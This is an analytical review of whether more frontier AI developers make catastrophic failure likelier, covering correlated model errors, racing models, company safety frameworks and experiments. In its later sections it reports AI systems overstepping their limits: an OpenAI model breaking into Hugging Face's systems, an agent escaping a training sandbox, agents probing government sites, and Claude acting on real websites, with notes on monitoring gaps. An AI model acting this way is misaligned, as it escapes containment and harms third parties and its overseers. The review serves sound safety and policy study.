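A company's name is a poor guide to how its model will fail, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure diversity from models' writing. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected up to 50 answers per model to each prompt. They then compressed the answers with a program that shrinks files by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers shrink much further together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came from how often each character appeared.

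Tieman and Markou compared this measure with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Across 703 pairs, models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. On a scale where zero is chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The average correlation was −0.216, so the measure explains about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models produces a better backup, but a buyer could use the method without access to a model's weights or training data.

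### How much agreement should we expect?

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and no model gets them wrong. The other 20% are hard, and each model independently gets half of them wrong. Each model then fails on 10% of questions, but three models fail together on 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if all questions were equally difficult.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that many studies overlook this. Garg had worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the 2021 hiring model. When they reanalyzed the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, estimating each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability, most of the unexplained correlations between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

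However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent, because any question that all of them got wrong looked hard. When they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the similarity between OpenAI's models became visible. Estimating difficulty from a group of similar models can therefore hide their similarity. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of how much agreement to expect can explain away any pattern of agreement.

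This is a strong objection to claims that the companies' models are becoming copies of each other, but it does much less to restore confidence in using one model as a backup for another. If three models give a hospital the same wrong diagnosis, the hospital is just as badly off whether the models are alike or the case was difficult. Knight and Leveson made a similar point in 1986, when they counted joint failures without first asking what caused them. The remedy does depend on the cause. Different training data could fix a gap the models share, but a hard problem may need a better model or a human expert.

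### Is uniformity bad?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one algorithm throughout an industry, mainly with examples from hiring. Critics worry that if employers all use the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whichever algorithms the employers use. They add that a single algorithm might be fairer, since it is easier to inspect and correct than ninety different ones.

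They take more seriously the objection that several different algorithms contain more information than one. But they point out that a single organisation could combine many algorithms into an ensemble and use that everywhere. The ensemble could do at least as well as separate firms with separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

The argument about jobs does not apply to AI safety, because the number of accidents is not fixed in advance. The argument about ensembles is harder to answer. One company could train five models on different data and get more varied errors than five companies that all use the same data. But a single owner could still withdraw or misuse all five models. Varied errors and separate ownership protect against different risks, and the number of companies measures only how separate the ownership is.

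### From wrong answers to dangerous failures

Benchmark errors are good evidence about ordinary mistakes. They give a bank reason to doubt that a second company's model will catch the first one's coding errors, and they suggest that a developer should be careful about using a rival's model as a judge. They are much weaker evidence about whether two models would both help make a weapon or both escape their developers' control.

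Models from different companies may differ more in safety behaviour than in knowledge, because each company decides which requests its models should refuse. This is consistent with the rough tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, which found different weaknesses in each company's models.

Attackers, however, choose their inputs deliberately. Two models might share only 1% of their weaknesses, but an attacker who found a shared one could use it against both. An average over thousands of exam questions is little help in estimating how hard such a weakness would be to find.

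Very rare failures are also almost impossible to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software and concluded that experiments could not justify assuming that failures are independent. If two models never failed together on HELM's 14,042 questions, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that joint failures happen less than about once in 4,700 questions. Showing that they happen less than once in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a joint failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real danger.

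Researchers can at least look for the more common failures that matter for safety. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checking model misses flaws from the model it supervises with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30% of the supervised model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is three, and the checker is much less useful than its general record suggests. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever either model changed. Ghanem also recommends checks that do not rely on language models, such as mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties. For the faults it covers, a proof checker may be more independent of a company's model than any rival's model is.

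## Does adding developers make the race more dangerous?

Competition may make all developers fail more often, even if their models fail in different ways. A company that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to shorten its tests or release a model it would otherwise have held back. In the earlier example, five developers with a 5% chance of failure each produced a weakest-link risk of 22.6%. If racing doubled each developer's chance of failure to 10%, that risk would rise to 41%.

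Most research on this question uses mathematical models of competing developers. These models show which incentives would make a race more dangerous, but not how real companies have behaved.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and many later models respond to it. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

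A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting its precautions.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The two effects balance when:

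s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, or s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With µ and e both equal to 1, teams choose a safety level of 50% in a two-team race and 20% in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so the whole increase comes from incentives. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it gives less weight to what would happen if it won with an unsafe system.

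The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two situations. In the bitter race, µ is 2 and e is 1. In the mild race, µ is 5 and e is 0.5, so capability matters more and the teams care less about losing.

| What each team knows | Bitter race, two teams | Bitter race, five teams | Mild race, two teams | Mild race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
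| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, the risk can fall from 3.0% to 1.3%. A team with this limited knowledge cuts corners only if its capability is low, and the best of five teams is likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks. This exception probably applies only weakly to frontier developers, because they can test each other's released models and so know a good deal about their rivals.

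The table also shows that the risk rises as teams learn more, which is surprising if you favour transparency. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model of a race between two competitors, luck also affects who wins. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, and those who learn that they are close compete harder. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer.

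Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, and found that the race became more dangerous as those precautions mattered more. Losers tend to be weaker competitors, which cut more corners, and each side can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. The original model may therefore understate the danger of adding a developer that is unlikely to win but could still cause an accident.

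### Racing for something that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

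If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This fixed-resource case seems relevant to computing power, since a new developer renting chips in a tight market takes some that its rivals would have used.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which the danger is so large that a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race beyond that point because, as Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

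Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe means a loss of 400 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400, or −25. A firm that stays out while a rival wins has an expected payoff of −100. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which gives a payoff of zero, but each would rather win than have a rival win.

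The critical number also determines whether richer firms are safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, more resources also make AGI less dangerous, because a firm that expects to gain from success has something to protect and can put more into both speed and safety. With more firms than that, extra resources increase the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore make a market with few developers more dangerous, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

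Nobody has measured the payoffs that determine the critical number, so it is hard to know whether three or four frontier developers are above or below it. The type of entrant matters too. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, adding a government-backed project that put safety before speed could make the race safer, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

### The price of a month's delay

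*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of each extra developer. The paper models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits.

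The hazard at any moment is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Slower development usually lowers H, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls when everyone takes a month longer.

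A developer accepts another month of delay only if:

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much less a developer values profits that arrive a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. At the value used here, 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by about 2.5.
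- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. It equals Π ÷ (Π + NB), where Π is the prize and B is what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses.

The condition comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by slowing down. Each developer accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so if one alone slows down by a month, the total falls by only V/N. That developer gives up r in postponed profits and κ(N − 1)π/N in reduced chances of winning the prize. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

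In the calculations that follow, the prize is three times what each developer keeps (Π = 3B). Adding developers lowers π, because there are more companies with something to keep, but this does not offset the larger number of rivals:

- Two developers: 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.60 = 5.0%
- Three developers: 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.50 = 8.3%
- Four developers: 4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 0.43 = 10.6%

A common rule that sets the same pace for everyone has a much lower threshold of r, or 0.25%. All the developers arrive together, so none falls behind, and the threshold reflects the whole hazard instead of one Nth of it.

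| | Hazard saving needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

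If everyone's delay saved 8.3% of hazard, a 75% chance of catastrophe would fall to about 73%. Three racing developers would each turn down a month's delay that saved less than that.

In this example, adding a third developer raises the risk by 22 percentage points, compared with six for a fourth. With four developers, each already puts as much computing power into capability as the model allows, with 5% reserved for safety, so adding a fifth makes no difference. The 6% risk under a common rule is harder to achieve than it looks, because developers would have to almost stop capability research and take more than four years longer. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

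### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 75% figure for three developers is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The model is therefore not evidence of whether three developers would really race that fast. It shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, and what would happen with more or fewer developers if competition were that strong.

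Gan also ran the calculation assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe with three racing developers. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5% to 10%, but if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits the assumed race, because impatience alone would make developers go faster than the model assumes.

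The risk depends heavily on κ, the prize for arriving first. If κ is half as large, three developers spend only 8% of their computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If κ is zero, so that speed has no effect on who wins, the chance falls to 12%. OpenAI's early lead did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it among enterprises, which is some reason to expect a lower κ. But a lead could be worth far more at the end of the takeoff period, if the first company to get there could use its AI to stay ahead.

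The model also fixes each developer's safety research at 5% of its computing power. Requiring 25% lowers the racing risk from 75% to about 54%, even though developers respond by racing harder and using all their remaining computing power for capability. Under a common rule with the same safety requirement, the risk is about 4%, so a minimum safety budget helps but doesn't remove the incentive to race.

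Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that each new developer makes the others less hazardous. The main version divides a fixed total hazard by N, so four developers at a given pace are no more dangerous than two. If each developer carries the same hazard however many others there are, the condition becomes:

V > 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The required saving is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With more than three developers, each is slightly more cautious, because the prize is a smaller part of what the industry stands to lose. But four developers would each have to produce a quarter less hazard to keep the total where it was with three, and they do not slow down that much. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, the total risk rises with each added developer.

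None of these versions includes the benefits of having several developers. In all of them, rivals do not test each other's models, and nobody can contain another company's escaped system. The calculations assume that one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so they estimate the risk that another developer adds but leave out any protection it might provide.

### When one developer slows down

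A cautious developer might hope to slow the whole race by setting an example. Gan holds one of three developers to a slower pace and works out how the other two respond.

| Share of computing power the cautious developer spends on capability | Share its two rivals spend | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three followed the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
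| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A near-complete stop by one company lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. That is still useful, but to achieve it the cautious company gives up most of its chance of leading.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one developer slows down a little, the others slow down too only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers the threshold is 3, the ratio assumed here, so the others do neither. With four it is 8, so the same ratio would make the others speed up. In Gan's model, setting an example works less well as the number of developers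 grows.

A promise by all the developers to slow down is also unstable if nobody enforces it. At the slow common pace, an extra month avoids only 0.25% of hazard, but a developer would need it to avoid 8.3% before giving up its chance of getting ahead. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would not change this calculation, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

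### If everyone published everything

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Each discovery then moves everyone forward equally, so each of the N developers has a 1/N chance of winning the prize whatever it does.

Publication also makes each developer take account of the whole danger. If one of three developers adds research, the shared pace rises by a third as much as it would if all three did. The benefit of arriving sooner and the added hazard shrink equally, so the developer weighs them in the same proportion as it would under a common rule. The condition for accepting a month's delay falls to V > r, and the developers choose the slow pace without anyone ordering them to.

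Real releases, including open-weight ones, are late and incomplete. A company keeps its head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private gives companies a reason to race again. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors could use the published findings or that criminals might misuse them. Partial openness may even help a follower catch up, turning a two-company race into a three-company one.

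### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning but argues that it overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores how racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

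*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that if the danger is great enough, building a superintelligent AI is a bad choice even when the rival stays out. The game is then a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

Let q be the chance of a catastrophe, W the value of winning and D the cost of a catastrophe. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and pausing is worth zero. Pausing is therefore better when:

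q > W ÷ (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. The table shows one side's expected payoffs above and below the cutoff, with W = 1, D = 9 and a loss of 1 for the side whose rival wins safely. If both build, they are equally likely to win.

| What the two sides do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
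| Only this side builds | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, pausing is better if the rival pauses (0 against −1.0), but building is still better if the rival builds (−1.8 against −2.6). So to stop a race, each side needs to believe both that the danger is serious and that the other will stop.

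This helps to explain why another model seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger would not deter a race. If the rival is going ahead anyway, each side loses the same amount from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. In the table, doubling the loss from a catastrophe would lower both of the last two rows by the same amount, and building would keep its advantage. Tan finds that greater danger widens the range of conditions in which developers race at an expected loss. The remedies in this model are liability large enough to make unsafe deployment unprofitable and an agreement to share the winner's prize.

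Tan assumes that the race is already under way, while in the stag hunt it may or may not start. A two-player model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND also becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The model suggests that developers will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Frontier developers today are closer to the situation Tan describes, but they can still change course as long as each can see whether the others do.

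### Can rivals watch each other slow down?

Developers can speed up, slow down and respond to each other for years, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms face no risk while the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle, but if it goes further, both risk a disaster that ends their profits.

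A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the hazard of racing. For illustration, let α be 2 and β be 1:

| Hazard of racing | If safety advances at half of top speed | If safety advances at 90% of top speed | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing |
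| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 | Pacing |

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety research allows. A leader that is not too far ahead waits for its rival to catch up, and then they advance together. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, partly because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. In the middle row, the same two firms facing the same danger could either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

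Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, six months after building it. If keeping pace with safety research means working at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Evaluators who work inside a company and report its progress could shorten the delay. Information about rivals therefore reduces the danger here, whereas the early finding was that it increases the danger. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to judge how hard they have to compete. When teams can respond over time, they can also use it to reward restraint.

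Trust matters as well as visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that would each stop if the other did, but suspect that the other might never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring can hurt at first, because a firm that expects to see its rival stop is tempted to let the rival stop first.

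Having more developers need not prevent them from stopping if they are rational, know this about each other and can see immediately when a rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a limit on the race extends from two firms to any number. Without that certainty, the number of developers matters. In the stag hunt above, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a developer with one rival does better to pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. With four rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 82% likely to pause for there to be a 44% chance that all of them do.

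## What has competition done to safety in practice?

The race models predict that developers will take fewer precautions when rivals are close, but they cannot show whether real companies do. Evidence about real behavior comes from three sources, none of it strong. The conduct of AI companies is the most relevant, but each of their decisions had several possible causes. Experiments can control the conditions of a race, but the participants are strangers competing for a few pounds. Studies of other industries, including garages and banks, cover thousands of real firms, and a few isolate the effect of competition fairly well, but those firms have different incentives from frontier developers.

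### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

The developers' own rules are the clearest sign that rivals influence safety decisions. Most leading developers have published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards each would require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists as one usual element a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

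A company that kept such a promise while its competitors carried on might lose its position without making anyone safer. In April 2025 OpenAI addressed this problem with a clause in its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

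Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions are weaker than they look. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, one more such system may add little to the overall risk, so the company can truthfully say that its adjustment makes little difference, and so can the next company. The least careful developer then sets the standard for the industry if every other developer stays only slightly stricter.

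The clause is also more likely to be triggered when there are more rival developers. If each rival has a 10% chance per year of releasing a system that would trigger it, the yearly chance of a trigger is 10% with one rival and 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) with four independent rivals.

Other developers have made similar exceptions. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause alone, and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense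 if competitors were racing ahead.

This is fairly good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, because the companies themselves give it as the reason. It is weaker evidence about how competition affects what they do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter safeguards in August and did not invoke the clause about rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, so the clause may not survive. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

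### Less time to test

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI hurried its testing. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that once took months, and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

Competition is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's shorter reviews, but the reports about them relied on unnamed sources. A shorter review is also not always worse, and OpenAI was automating more of its tests, which let it run more of them per day. A proper comparison would require knowing how many faults each review found and missed, and nobody outside the company has those figures.

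The events of summer 2026 also revealed a gap in monitoring. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every training run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

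A company with a fixed number of chips that adds such monitoring can do only 83% (1/1.2) of the work it could do without it, which puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that skip the monitoring. OpenAI has not said that competition caused the gap, and it may instead have underestimated its models.

### Stopping while rivals continue

OpenAI's conduct since then is the best evidence that restraint is possible under competition. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

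OpenAI did this without its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, had said days earlier that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

However, OpenAI had less choice than this suggests, because its framework already committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold (Fortune, 2026). The pause was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

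OpenAI paused a second time in late September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. This pause covered both training and testing of the company's most capable models. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*) and used it to argue for shared rules that would stop careful companies from falling behind.

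During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Competition for business customers may have encouraged caution in this case.

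OpenAI faced other pressures in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes lawmakers and technical experts demanding a slowdown, though President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was also short of computing power. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that this motivated the pause, but it makes it harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up.

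Anthropic's main act of restraint came in October, when it said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company's report announcing the suspension, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. Competition doesn't explain the decision well, since the restriction makes tests less realistic and brings no obvious commercial gain. But the restriction probably costs much less than a pause in training.

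Having several developers may have helped uncover these problems. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident before Anthropic reported that its own models had breached real systems. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have given Anthropic a reason to check its records, or at least to publish what it found.

In nearly all these cases, the developer acted after something had gone wrong. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted only two weeks, and it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer without rivals. The public record is also uneven, because companies announce their restraint but evidence of haste usually becomes public only through leaks.

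### Racing for money

An experiment can hold other factors constant. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in an online game about two companies racing to develop a technology. The analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

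| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

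The table gives the average payoffs these rules imply for a nine-round race, followed by how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

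Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, but people were not more careful. Their general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The payoffs may explain the first result. One Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the riskiest group it brings only a 10% chance of a setback. Like the 2013 race model, the game gives the whole prize to whoever is slightly ahead.

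Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than those in the 60% group, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

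The result in the study's title comes from an exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the data. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, for example, to about 65%.

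The effect of falling behind was smaller and much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, enough to raise a player's chance of choosing it from 50% to 57%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another than that falling behind causes it.

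It also provides no direct evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because every race had two players. A setback could hurt only the winner, whereas the harm people fear most from AI would fall on rivals and the public.

### Language models play the same game

In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the game to language models and added races with three to five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player version, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates: 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56%.

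The larger races showed no steady effect of adding competitors:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4-nano's 54% against one rival and its 84% against two are not directly comparable, because Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player condition. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 per round in a two-player race, earned 0.33 with three players, and lost 0.2 with five. Any difference could come from these payoffs or from the longer instructions instead of the extra rivals.

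The models may not have understood the race either. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling models to play a cautious or a risk-loving executive changed their rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results could matter to a company that lets AI agents make commercial decisions, but they are very weak evidence about how the people who run AI companies behave.

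### Garages, reactors and banks

Researchers have measured the effects of competition on safety much more directly in older industries, and the results differ.

Competition does harm in vehicle inspection. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the rules limited what they could charge, stations could not easily compete on price. They competed instead by offering the leniency drivers wanted, even though it was illegal.

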